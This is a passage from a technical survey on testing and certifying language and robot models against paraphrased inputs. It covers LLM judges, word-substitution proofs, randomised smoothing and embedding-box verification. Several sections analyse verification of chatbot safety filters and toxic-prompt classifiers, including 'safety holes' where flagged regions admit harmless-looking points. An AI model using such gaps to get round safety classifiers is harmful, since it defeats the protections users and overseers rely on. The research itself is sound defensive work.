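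Voting also removes good examples, because people make mistakes on ordinary text. Even after passing a qualifying test, each AdvGLUE worker labeled between 80% (on MNLI) and 89% (on sentiment) of unaltered sentences correctly. If their mistakes were independent, between 9% and 25% of unaltered examples would fail the four-of-five rule. Subtle examples would tend to be rejected more often, so the surviving set is probably easier than the original task as well as cleaner.

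### Two language-model judges and 262 rewrites

By 2026, researchers were using language models for much of the filtering, since these can follow a detailed definition of equivalence and cost little. The check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, from October, is a careful example. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, contains 285 prompts in which a model must choose what to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it.

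Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep every physical detail and the order of the two options. Two language models judged whether each rewrite meant the same, kept the task's constraints, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. The last requirement keeps the set from filling up with trivial edits. Of the 285 rewrites, 262 passed.

The authors read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes of meaning. But a random sample of 50 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, slightly more than the 5% in the calculation above.

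Four models showed no reliable shift, but the estimates vary a lot in precision. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate of choosing the person or animal first fell by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.3 to a rise of 0.3. For Jev 1.13, a model that picks from fixed options, it fell by 5.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 22.3 to a rise of 9.8. The interval for Jev 1.13 is wide enough to allow a large effect even on the tested rewrites, which are the only ones the paper's conclusion covers.

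### Reworded instructions for a robot

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, checked their judge much more thoroughly and got worse results. They study robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their main model, OpenVLA, had learned each task in a simulator from one fixed instruction, and the usual benchmark tests it on exactly the same wording.

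Claude Opus 5 wrote about 2,000 paraphrases of 40 instructions. Each paraphrase had to be accepted by a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, and have an embedding similarity of at least 0.55 to the original. Of the 118 rejections, 115 came from the judge and three from the similarity threshold. The judge rejected one paraphrase because it told the robot to drop an object instead of placing it carefully. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.93, well above the threshold.

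One of the researchers then audited all 240 paraphrases that the robots had received, in shuffled order and without seeing which type of rewrite each one was. A paraphrase passed only if a robot that followed the original instruction exactly would also have followed the paraphrase exactly. The auditor rejected 78 (32%), although the judge had passed them all.

The 32% figure is the judgement of one auditor, who knew the study's hypotheses and recorded no reasons. Strict labelling may account for some of it. The selection procedure probably raised it too, because the researchers had picked the accepted paraphrases that differed most from one another, and a bad paraphrase is likely to differ from the rest. Still, a judge explicitly told to be strict accepted many rewrites that a careful reader would reject.

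On a set of tasks about moving a particular bowl, OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original instructions and 47.6% with paraphrased ones, a fall of 38.0 points. The fall was 35.7 points on the paraphrases that the auditor had approved. Invalid paraphrases made little difference to the size of the fall because OpenVLA failed so often on valid ones.

Rejected paraphrases mattered more for a stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT. On a set of tasks where only the instruction identifies the goal, paraphrasing lowered its score by 10.4 points overall. The drop was 8.6 points on approved paraphrases and 17.3 on rejected ones, presumably because the robot sometimes followed the altered instruction.

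The study also suggests that a strict similarity filter would hide many of OpenVLA's failures. Paraphrases that only replaced words with synonyms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the original and lowered OpenVLA's score by 14.8 points. Those that changed the sentence structure had an average similarity of 0.86 and lowered it by 48.0 points. With only approved paraphrases, the drops were 16.9 and 48.8 points, so bad paraphrases don't explain the difference. A tester who set the threshold at 0.9 to be safe would tend to keep the synonym paraphrases, discard the restructured ones and conclude that OpenVLA was far more robust than it is.

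Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further on demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. Paraphrases no longer reduced its success rate, while a control version given the same amount of extra training on the original wording still lost 32.0 points. The improvement carried over to more conversational phrasings that neither version had trained on, where the control lost 26.4 points and the paraphrase-trained version showed no measurable drop.

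A robot could also achieve this by ignoring its instructions, so the researchers gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It carried out the original task only 2.8% of the time, so it was still using its instructions. However, the training paraphrases had passed the same filter as the test ones, so many may have paired an instruction whose meaning had changed with the original movements, which would teach the robot to overlook small but real differences. Its success rate fell by only 1.9 points on the paraphrases that the auditor had rejected, although a larger fall might have been correct. Because the labels came from a single annotator, the researchers could not tell whether the robot had become too insensitive or the auditor had been too strict.

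## Why proofs for word substitution do not extend to paraphrase

A certificate covers every member of a stated set of rewordings, so it can't miss a failure within that set the way a test on sampled paraphrases can. Researchers have certificates for some such sets. The best-known example is in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), where the adversary may replace any or all of the words in a text, but only with words from fixed lists.

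### A proof that covers 10^19 sentences

Each word has up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. With the original word, that makes nine choices per position, so a 20-word sentence has up to $9^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{19}$. The film reviews in the IMDB dataset are much longer, and although many words have no substitutes, the median review has $10^{31}$ versions, too many for any computer to run the classifier on all of them.

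Interval bound propagation avoids this by never looking at individual sentences:

1. Look up the vectors of the nine words allowed at each position. For 20 words, that is 180 vectors.
2. At each position, find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. These define a box that contains all nine vectors.
3. Go through the network layer by layer and work out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the ranges of its inputs. For a weighted sum, the highest value uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights.
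4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, the classifier is right on every version of the sentence.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.4, −0.1) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.3), and a unit adds the first coordinate to twice the second. The three words give 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 0.3 in the second, so the bounds are 0.4 and 2.0. The interval between them contains the true values but is much wider than their range, because the box includes points such as (0.6, −0.1) that match no word. The proof succeeds if the classifier needs a value above 0 but fails if it needs a value above 1, even though the values for all three words exceed 1.

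The bounds tend to get looser with every layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the bounds tight. Their best network was provably right on every version of 74.2% of the IMDB reviews they tested. When they searched for harmful substitutions, it stayed right on 75.0%, so the true figure lies between the two. A network with ordinary training stayed right on only 8% (12% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings), and the method could certify almost none of its answers. However, the robust network was less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 81% compared with 89%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

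The method depends on three properties of the set. All versions have the same number of words, so each position has its own list. The choice at one position doesn't restrict the choice at another, so the boxes can be built separately. The words on each list have similar vectors, so a small box can enclose them.

Jia and colleagues had to change the attack they started from, which made substitutions one at a time and checked each against the text as already altered, so one change could allow or rule out another. They called this "a hard-to-define attack surface" and replaced it with lists of allowed substitutions that depend only on the original sentence.

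### What one paraphrase does to the proof

The sentence about the child and one of its rewordings show how all three properties fail:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | there | is | no | pleasure | in | watching | a | child | suffer |
| Paraphrase | watching | a | child | suffer | brings | no | pleasure | – | – |

The difference in length is the easiest problem to fix, since a program can fill the two empty positions with a blank symbol. But the two sentences have different words at every position. To cover both sentences, the list for position 1 would have to contain "there" and "watching", the list for position 2 "is" and "a", and so on.

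Independent choices from these lists give $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but we want only two, the original and its paraphrase. Most of the others are gibberish. The word "no" is at position 3 in the original and position 6 in the paraphrase, so a quarter of the combinations (128) lack it, such as "there is child pleasure in watching a child suffer". A certificate for the whole set would require the classifier to label all 512 negative. A classifier that responds sensibly to a missing "no" would fail this test even if it classified both real sentences correctly.

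The boxes also become much larger. The box at position 3 now has to contain both "no" and "child", which probably have very different vectors, and each additional paraphrase would add another unrelated word to most of the lists. Enclosing the words tightly was hard even with near-synonyms. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors to fit their boxes better, and without it they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews.

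Interval bounds are hard to apply to large networks, even when the set consists only of synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the depth of the network and were too loose to use on BERT. BERT is small by current standards, so extending the method to a modern language model would be difficult whatever the set.

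Researchers have relaxed the requirement of fixed length. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the user write small programs that insert, delete, replace or swap parts of a text. To train robust models, they search over some of these changes and bound the effect of the rest. The replacement rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, such as "color" to "colour", would fit this format well, but paraphrasing in general would not, because nobody knows how to write it as a short program of edits.

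La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) make the general objection in *The King is Naked* that a model robust to word changes in "the movie was good" should also classify "the film was nice" correctly, but may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". The last phrase has the same sentiment but isn't a strict paraphrase. They propose testing models on linguistic rules instead, such as one that negates a sentence in various ways. Their definition of robustness compares the model's average performance on the sentences a rule generates with its ordinary performance. This test covers much more varied sentences, but an average over generated examples doesn't certify robustness.

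### Four ways to describe the set

A different description of the paraphrases might suit a verifier better. The obvious candidates are a list, a score threshold, everything a generator can produce, and the ideal set.

A program can certify a deterministic model on a list of paraphrases by running it on every sentence, but the certificate covers only those sentences. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* takes this approach and uses a proof checker, Lean, to confirm the calculation. Lean can't confirm that the listed edits preserve meaning, so the framework assumes that they do and names this assumption "ParaphraseOracle". It is one of five assumptions in the framework that rest on statistics or on the judgement of people or models, and further proof doesn't remove them.

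A program can check whether a given sentence belongs to a set defined by a score threshold, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues put on round-trip probabilities. Verification is harder because it requires bounding the loss over all the members, including those nobody has written down. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $2 \times 10^{42}$ nine-word strings. If the score is an embedding similarity or the output of a language-model judge, there is no obvious way to find all the members except by scoring the strings one at a time.

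The round-trip probability is a partial exception. It is a product of next-word probabilities, so adding a word to a sentence cannot raise it. A program could therefore build sentences word by word, drop every opening that falls below the threshold, and eventually find every member of the set. If a sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.1, at most 12,500 openings of any length remain, which is manageable. If that probability is one in a million, as it might be for a long sentence, the limit is 1.25 billion. But even a complete search would only produce a long list, including all the false paraphrases that the threshold admits.

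The third candidate is the support of a generator, meaning every sentence it could produce with a probability above zero. Language models turn their scores $z$ for the possible next words into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

A language model's softmax gives every word a nonzero probability of coming next. Apart from rounding and length limits, the set of rewrites it can produce therefore contains every string of words, including reviews that say the opposite of the original. Only a model that gives the same answer to every input could be certified robust over this set.

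A tester could shrink the support by letting the generator choose only from the 40 most probable next words. That still allows up to $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, different 20-word outputs. The problem is that the 40 words depend on the words already chosen, so the box at each position would have to hold every word that any earlier choice could lead to. The number of outputs alone isn't the problem, since the median IMDB review has nearly as many versions under word substitution. Weighting the sentences by their probability makes more sense, but gives a bound on the failure probability instead of a certificate.

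These points about thresholds and generators follow from the definitions but are not published theorems. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska do discuss the difficulty for the ideal paraphrase set. They define valid inputs through an "oracle" that always answers correctly and rejects any text outside the task, and they say that humans play this role in practice. People can judge a few hundred sentences, but verification requires a rule that settles every case. A language-model judge would provide such a rule, but it makes mistakes, such as those the auditor found in the robot study.

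Repeatedly applying edits that are safe on their own does not reliably build the ideal set, because changes that each seem acceptable can add up to a different meaning. The same problem arises with single words. Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat neighbouring words as identical, which would automatically make it robust to substitution. But chains of neighbours put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

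A useful description of the set of paraphrases may still be possible. For example, someone could write a grammar that generates a large family of good paraphrases in a form that a verifier can use, though a proof based on it would not cover paraphrases that the grammar can't produce.

### Certificates for a number of edits

Another approach is to certify a model against all changes up to a given size, whether or not they preserve meaning. If the allowed size were large enough, the certificate would cover paraphrases. Randomised smoothing can provide such certificates without analysing the network's internals, so it works with large models.

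Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Text-CRS* that the method builds a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. A calculation then shows how far the input could change before another answer might win. *Text-CRS* certifies against word substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It leaves out attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, which according to the paper have difficulty preserving the original meaning.

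In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) randomly delete words. Each word typically has a 90% chance of being deleted, which leaves about 23 words of a 230-word review. The classifier is trained on such fragments. It classifies 1,000 of them to choose an answer by vote and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate.

Suppose someone replaces one word of the review. In 90% of the copies that word disappears anyway, and what remains is the same as before. The replacement can therefore change at most 10% of the votes. With $r$ replacements, all the changed words disappear together with probability $0.9^r$, so at most $1 - 0.9^r$ of the votes can change. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the answer is safe as long as

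$$1 - p^r \le \frac{\text{lead}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the deletion probability and the lead is the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The largest $r$ that satisfies it is the certified radius. With $p = 0.9$, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6, because seven edits could change 52% of the votes.

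The vote shares are estimates from a sample, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the voting system, not the original classifier. On IMDB, voting on fragments lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3%.

Two later methods try to increase the radius. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, which can usually tolerate losing more. A tuned version raised the mean radius on a set of emails from 5.0 edits to 12.4. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested with GPT-3.5, replaces words with synonyms instead of deleting them and discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. Its certificates cover only substitutions, and they apply to a shortened text in which a language model has kept the most informative words. A paraphrase might well change which words the model keeps.

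### How far away real paraphrases are

The RobustAlpacaEval paraphrases provide a yardstick, since Cao and colleagues measured an average distance of about 0.72 edits per word between them. The last column of this table applies that rate to the texts used to test the certificates:

| Method | Texts | Average words | Certified radius, in edits | Edits at 0.72 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED | News items (AG News) | 38 | 2 (median) | 27 |
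| CERT-ED | Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 2 (median) | 167 |
| CERT-ED | Emails (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 6 (median) | 165 |
| CERT-ED | Satirical and real news (SatNews) | 385 | 8 (median) | 278 |
| AdaptDel | Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 2.9 (mean) | 167 |
| AdaptDel, tuned | Emails (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 12.4 (mean) | 165 |
| CluCERT | News items (AG News) | 38 before shortening | 3.5 (mean) | 27 |

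The typical paraphrase is about 8 to 80 times too far away. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from user requests that Cao and colleagues deliberately reworded in varied ways, and people may paraphrase long documents more lightly, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. The rate is also not unusual for language-model paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025), a benchmark that rewords texts to test embedding models, reports an average edit distance of 0.81 for Gemma-3-27b, though it may scale the distance differently.

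Certificates do cover the mildest paraphrases. Many of the adversaries that Ribeiro and colleagues found change a single word, such as "sort" for "kind". But even back-translation often changes more than that. Federmann and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 word edits for French, which is more than CERT-ED's median certified radius on news items.

The number of texts a certificate covers can be a misleading measure of how much rewording it covers. For the emails, the median certified region of the tuned AdaptDel contains at least $10^{72}$ texts, but nearly all of them are the original with about a dozen arbitrary edits, so hardly any would be full rewordings.

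Deleting more words would not close the gap. To certify 165 edits with CERT-ED's formula, the deletion rate $p$ must satisfy $p^{165} \ge 0.5$ even if the vote is unanimous, which means deleting at least 99.58% of the words. A 228-word email would then keep about one word on average, and 38% of its copies would be blank. The classifier gives every blank copy the same label. If that label is "not spam", no spam email can get a unanimous vote, so the method can't certify any spam email at this distance. The result is nearly the same for any long text at 0.72 edits per word, because the average number of surviving words is always about $\ln 2 / 0.72$, or 0.96.

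A large certified radius is undesirable, even if a better smoothing method might reach one, because deleting a single "no" can reverse the meaning. Turning the original sentence about the child into the paraphrase in the table above takes eight edits (five deletions and three insertions). A classifier with a certificate for all texts within eight edits would have to give the version without "no" the same label as the original, which would be wrong.

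Even a small radius can have this problem. CluCERT reports an average radius of 1.16 substitutions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its definition of the radius requires the answer to stay the same whichever word changes, including a number. But a correct model should usually change its answer when a number changes. CluCERT's own random changes are synonyms, which rarely change the correct answer, but the stated guarantee is not limited to synonyms.

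If moving a whole phrase counted as one edit, the two sentences about the child would be closer together, but so would "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which differ in meaning. The AdaptDel paper acknowledges this difficulty when it calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

A tester could still combine a list with smoothing by sampling several paraphrases and certifying a few edits around each one. This would cover typos and small changes in every sampled phrasing, but not the phrasings in between. At 0.72 edits per word, two 20-word versions of a request are about 14 edits apart, so a radius of two edits around each leaves a gap of about ten.

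## Verifying a region around embedded paraphrases

Certificates that cover a limited number of edits are inadequate for paraphrases, which can differ in many words. Paraphrases may be closer together as vectors, since sentence encoders learn to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, therefore defined the uncertainty set over vectors instead of text. They embedded a sentence and several rewordings of it, drew a box around the resulting points, and used a verifier to try to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

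They intended the classifiers as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that the system can give a fixed, truthful answer. It was trained on 6,800 messages, and in half of them the user asks, or may be asking, whether they are talking to a machine. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to avoid answering, and was trained on 2,917 questions from Reddit.

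### Building the box

The method has four steps:

1. Generate rewordings of each sentence that the classifier should flag. Some are typos ("Are you a ronot?") and some are word-level edits ("Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?"). For changes to the whole sentence, the researchers used Polyjuice, a program that writes altered versions of a sentence and doesn't always keep its meaning. In later experiments they asked the language model Vicuna-13B to rephrase each sentence five times.
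2. Embed the sentence and its rewordings with a sentence encoder. The vectors that reach the classifier have 30 coordinates.
3. Enclose the vectors in a box, as Jia and colleagues did with the vectors of a word and its substitutes.
4. Run a verifier on the classifier and the box.

The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs. That makes 4,226 parameters, or 10^4 to the nearest power of ten.

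A box fits a set of points loosely. The tightest convex shape around them is their convex hull, which in two dimensions looks like a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. But the time needed to construct a hull around $p$ points in $m$ dimensions grows as $p^{m/2}$. For the 3,400 robot questions in 30 dimensions, this is about $10^{53}$ steps, while a box needs only two numbers per coordinate.

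This rules out a hull around the whole dataset, but the obstacle looks less serious for a single sentence. Seven points in 30 dimensions form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. A verifier that accepts linear constraints could probably work with the weights directly. Casadio and colleagues instead use boxes, which all verifiers support, and rotate them to fit better.

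The points (0, 0), (4, 4), (1.8, 2.2) and (2.2, 1.8) lie close to a diagonal line. An upright box around them is 4 by 4, with an area of 16, and also contains (1, 3), where a sentence with another meaning might lie. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the box around the points is 5.66 long and 0.57 wide. Its area is 3.2, compared with 1.6 for the convex hull, and it no longer contains (1, 3). Singular value decomposition gives the angle to use by finding the directions in which the points vary most. The reduction in volume can be much larger in high dimensions, since halving every side of a 30-dimensional box divides its volume by about a billion.

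### Verifiability and generalisability

The encoder can turn any sentence into a vector, but most vectors in the box don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for the related problem of the encoder putting sentences with different meanings close together.

They measure the quality of a set of regions in two ways. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves that the classifier gives the right label to every point. Generalisability is the share of a separate collection of embedded rewordings that land in at least one region:

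$$\text{generalisability} = \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

Here $V$ is the collection of embedded rewordings and $S_1, \dots, S_l$ are the regions. A region can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table compares boxes around rewordings with plain cubes, which extend a fixed distance from the original sentence in every coordinate:

| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Generalisability |
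|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cube, ±0.005 | 88.7% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot | Cube, ±0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot | Box around word-level edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical | Cube, ±0.005 | 97.9% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cube, ±0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Box around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The verifier ERAN relies on approximate bounds, so it can fail to prove a true property. Given enough time, Marabou finds either a proof or a counterexample.

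The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since on the medical data they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. A single large box around all the robot questions, trimmed to exclude the other messages, contained 50.9% of the rewordings but could not be verified.

The boxes do better than cubes of similar size. On the robot data, the word-edit boxes have almost the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet they contain more rewordings and Marabou verified more of them. On the medical data, the boxes' advantage is almost entirely that they are easier to verify. The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes but contain only 28 more rewordings.

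The generalisability figures count every region, whether or not the verifier succeeded on it, so 47.7% is not the share of robot rewordings that have a guarantee. The robot figure is also limited because the rewordings in this test were all typos and word-level edits, with no paraphrases of whole sentences. The medical collection did include Polyjuice rewrites, mixed in with the smaller edits.

### Training on the boxes

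Vectors are continuous, so the gradient search used on images works inside a box. Casadio and colleagues adapted it to take larger steps along the box's longer sides. The classifier then trains on the worst point in each box, so its training follows the min-max objective with the box as the uncertainty set.

The next table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified after each kind of training:

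| Training | Robot, word-edit boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, with the rewordings added to the data | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Worst points in ±0.05 cubes | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Worst points in the boxes | 45.1% | 82.2% |

Adding the rewordings as extra data didn't help, and on the medical data it hurt. Training on the worst points in the boxes helped a lot and lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences by only about one point.

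Casadio and colleagues attribute the benefit to the information about meaning that the boxes contain. The medical result with Marabou supports this, but on the robot data the cubes did nearly as well. With ERAN, the classifier trained on cubes did slightly better on the Polyjuice boxes, at 59.8% compared with 57.4%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching a region of about the right size, whatever its exact shape.

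The choice of verifier matters about as much as the training. On the same medical classifier, a third verifier, α,β-CROWN, succeeded on 88.4% of the same boxes. A fourth, CORA, succeeded on 29.1% with boxes and 55.7% with zonotopes, shapes that can fit the points more closely.

A classifier that flags every message would pass verification on every box, because all the boxes surround sentences it should flag. Training on the boxes pushes a classifier toward flagging more messages. In a later experiment with Vicuna rewrites, this training raised the share of reworded robot questions that the classifier caught from 71.9% to 94.7%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 94.8% to 81.3%.

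The effect was much stronger with an encoder of 2.7 billion parameters. On ordinary test messages, the trained classifier caught 99.8% of the robot questions, but only 60.2% of the messages it flagged were robot questions. If the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of message, the classifier flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones.

### A sentence with another meaning inside the box

One message in the robot dataset reads "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the researchers build a box from this rewrite, the box contains its vector, so a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat small talk as a question about the chatbot's identity.

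Casadio and colleagues call a case like this an embedding error. They measure the error rate as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class, using rewordings of sentences that the classifier should not flag. In the worst case they found errors in 3 of the 3,400 robot regions (0.09%), and none in the 989 medical regions. One of the sentences that caused an error was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?" The count appears to include only errors in verified regions, and Marabou had verified about 744 of the 3,400 in that run. If so, the rate among verified regions would be about 0.4%, which is still low.

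But this measure can't detect the "are you one?" error. Vicuna's rewrite came from a robot question, so it is counted as one and even raises generalisability. Human ratings suggest that such rewrites are common. Two annotators each checked 50 Vicuna rewrites from the robot dataset and judged that 20% and 24% no longer deserved the original label. They often disagreed about which ones, so the figures are rough. If one in five rewrites is wrong and the errors are independent, about two thirds of boxes built from five Vicuna rewrites contain at least one wrong rewrite.

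The researchers also tried a similarity filter, which discarded a third of the Vicuna rewrites of robot questions, but they could not tell whether the discarded rewrites were the bad ones. They point out that some extra flags are only a nuisance for a filter of this kind. The same mistake would be dangerous in a region meant to contain only safe requests.

### What the proof establishes

If a box $B$ is verified, the classifier provably flags every vector in it. The system therefore flags any sentence $s$ whose embedding $E(s)$ lies in $B$, where $E$ is the encoder. The proof covers only the few thousand parameters that come after the encoder, which itself has 22 million parameters in the smallest version and 2.7 billion in the largest. Nothing guarantees that the encoder will map a good paraphrase into $B$.

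The proof adds very little for any particular sentence, because anyone who has embedded the sentence to check whether it falls in the box can just as easily run the classifier on it. The proof is useful as an assurance about sentences nobody has written yet, so its value depends on how many of those will fall in verified boxes.

The experiment with Vicuna seems to address this by counting only verified regions, but it is weak evidence about new paraphrases because it may have tested the classifiers on the same rewordings used to build the boxes. Its best classifiers had a generalisability of 70.6% on the medical data and 21.7% on the robot data, close to the verifiability figures of 73.5% and 21.9%. The medical test collection contains 15,530 rewordings, exactly as many as the researchers generated for building the boxes. If they are the same rewordings, nearly all of them lie in a box automatically,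 and generalisability mostly repeats verifiability. The similarity filter kept 96.2% of these rewordings, and 96.2% of 73.5% is 70.7%, almost the same as the measured 70.6%.

Other evidence suggests that many paraphrases would fall outside these regions. *LAG-XAI* (2026), a study of the geometry of paraphrases, found an average angle of 44 degrees between the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrase. For vectors of length 1, this is a distance of 0.75. Even the corners of the larger cubes are only 0.27 from the centre. The comparison is rough because the encoders and the number of coordinates may differ, but it helps explain why small regions miss so many paraphrases.

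### Boxes at the last layer of a large model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied rotated boxes to much larger classifiers, which detect toxic prompts. They built versions from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. To keep verification simple, they put the boxes at the model's last layer, where only a weighted sum and a threshold remain. The lowest possible sum over a box has an exact formula:

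$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on coordinate $i$, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the box's limits, and $b$ is a constant. If $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

The researchers drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts. For all three models, whether they used one box or several, they found points inside the boxes that the classifier would accept as harmless. They call these points safety holes, but they can't turn the points back into prompts, so no one knows whether any prompt has a vector at one of them.

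When a classifier scores prompts with a weighted sum, its lowest score over a convex hull always occurs at one of the original points. If it flags all the known toxic prompts, it therefore flags their entire hull, and any counterexample must come from the extra space that the box adds. Checking the prompts one by one is enough to verify the hull without constructing it.

The box around Llama's vectors was too large to verify, yet it contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held back for testing. Kezins and colleagues also fitted probability distributions to the vectors and obtained certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the standard threshold. These percentages apply to vectors drawn from the fitted distributions, not to the prompts people write.

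### Learned perturbation sets

A generator avoids one half of the embedding gap, because every point that goes into it produces an actual input for the classifier. Wong and Kolter used this idea for images. Their generator $g$ takes a picture $x$ and a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that determines how to alter the picture. The uncertainty set contains everything the generator can make from a ball of latent vectors:

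$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The generator $g$ is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes both the original and the altered picture and produces latent vectors that describe the change. The decoder learns to recreate the altered picture from the original and one of these vectors. A third network uses only the original to predict which latent vectors are likely. Training penalises poor reconstructions and differences between the encoder's output and the third network's prediction. The second penalty keeps the useful latent vectors close together, so that a ball can contain them.

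Wong and Kolter define their two criteria for a real pair $(x, \tilde{x})$ as follows:

- **Necessary subset:** some member of $S(x)$ is within a small distance $\delta$ of the real altered picture $\tilde{x}$.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** when $z$ is drawn at random from the ball, the model gives $\tilde{x}$ at least a certain probability on average.

They prove that good training results imply both. For the first, suppose the average squared reconstruction error is $e$, and take a ball that holds half the probability of the encoder's proposals. If every point in it had an error above $2e$, the average would exceed $e$, so at least one point has an error of at most $2e$. The rest of the proof shows that this point also lies in a ball around the third network's prediction, which that network makes without seeing the altered picture.

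There is no such limit on the worst member of the set. With twelve kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, the closest member had an average error of about 0.005, a random member 0.029 and the most distant one 0.17. Some spread is necessary, because a foggy picture should differ from a blurred one, but the theorem allows members that don't resemble any real corruption.

At a radius that covered about three quarters of the real corruptions, the classifier trained on the worst members got 55.6% of pictures right under attack, compared with 17.8% after training on the real corruptions alone. Randomised smoothing in the latent space certified no pictures at that radius, but it certified 39.4% at a smaller radius that covered half of the corruptions.

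The main obstacle to doing this with text would be the first criterion, which needs a distance for which a small error is harmless. No such distance is known for sentences. The second criterion carries over, because language models already assign probabilities to sentences. Training data would be a smaller obstacle, since large collections such as ParaNMT-50M already exist.

The search for the worst case would also fail. It follows the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the generator to $z$. A text generator chooses discrete words, so a small change in $z$ usually leaves the sentence unchanged until a word switches, and the gradient gives no direction for the search.

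Smoothing might still work, because it only requires running the generator many times with different latent vectors. But it would certify the vote over sentences generated from the original, which isn't available when a user types only a paraphrase. Generating variations of the paraphrase instead could give a different vote. The same problem arises with image generators.

Later work on learned sets has included the generator in the verification problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for image classifiers, restating the guarantee for learned sets and illustrating it on handwritten digits and small photographs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that joins a generator to a digit classifier. The verifier must prove that the classifier correctly labels every slanted version of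 a digit that the generator can make from a latent ball. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that this benchmark was still in use a year later, as was safeNLP, the text benchmark from Casadio's group. The generator benchmark uses only images, while safeNLP uses boxes around embedded sentences.

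## What sampling paraphrases can guarantee

Sampling can bound how often a model fails on a particular generator's paraphrases of an input, but it can't rule out that some paraphrase makes the model fail. The bound doesn't require a verifier, a measure of distance between sentences or a description of the whole set of paraphrases.

### The chance of missing a rare failure

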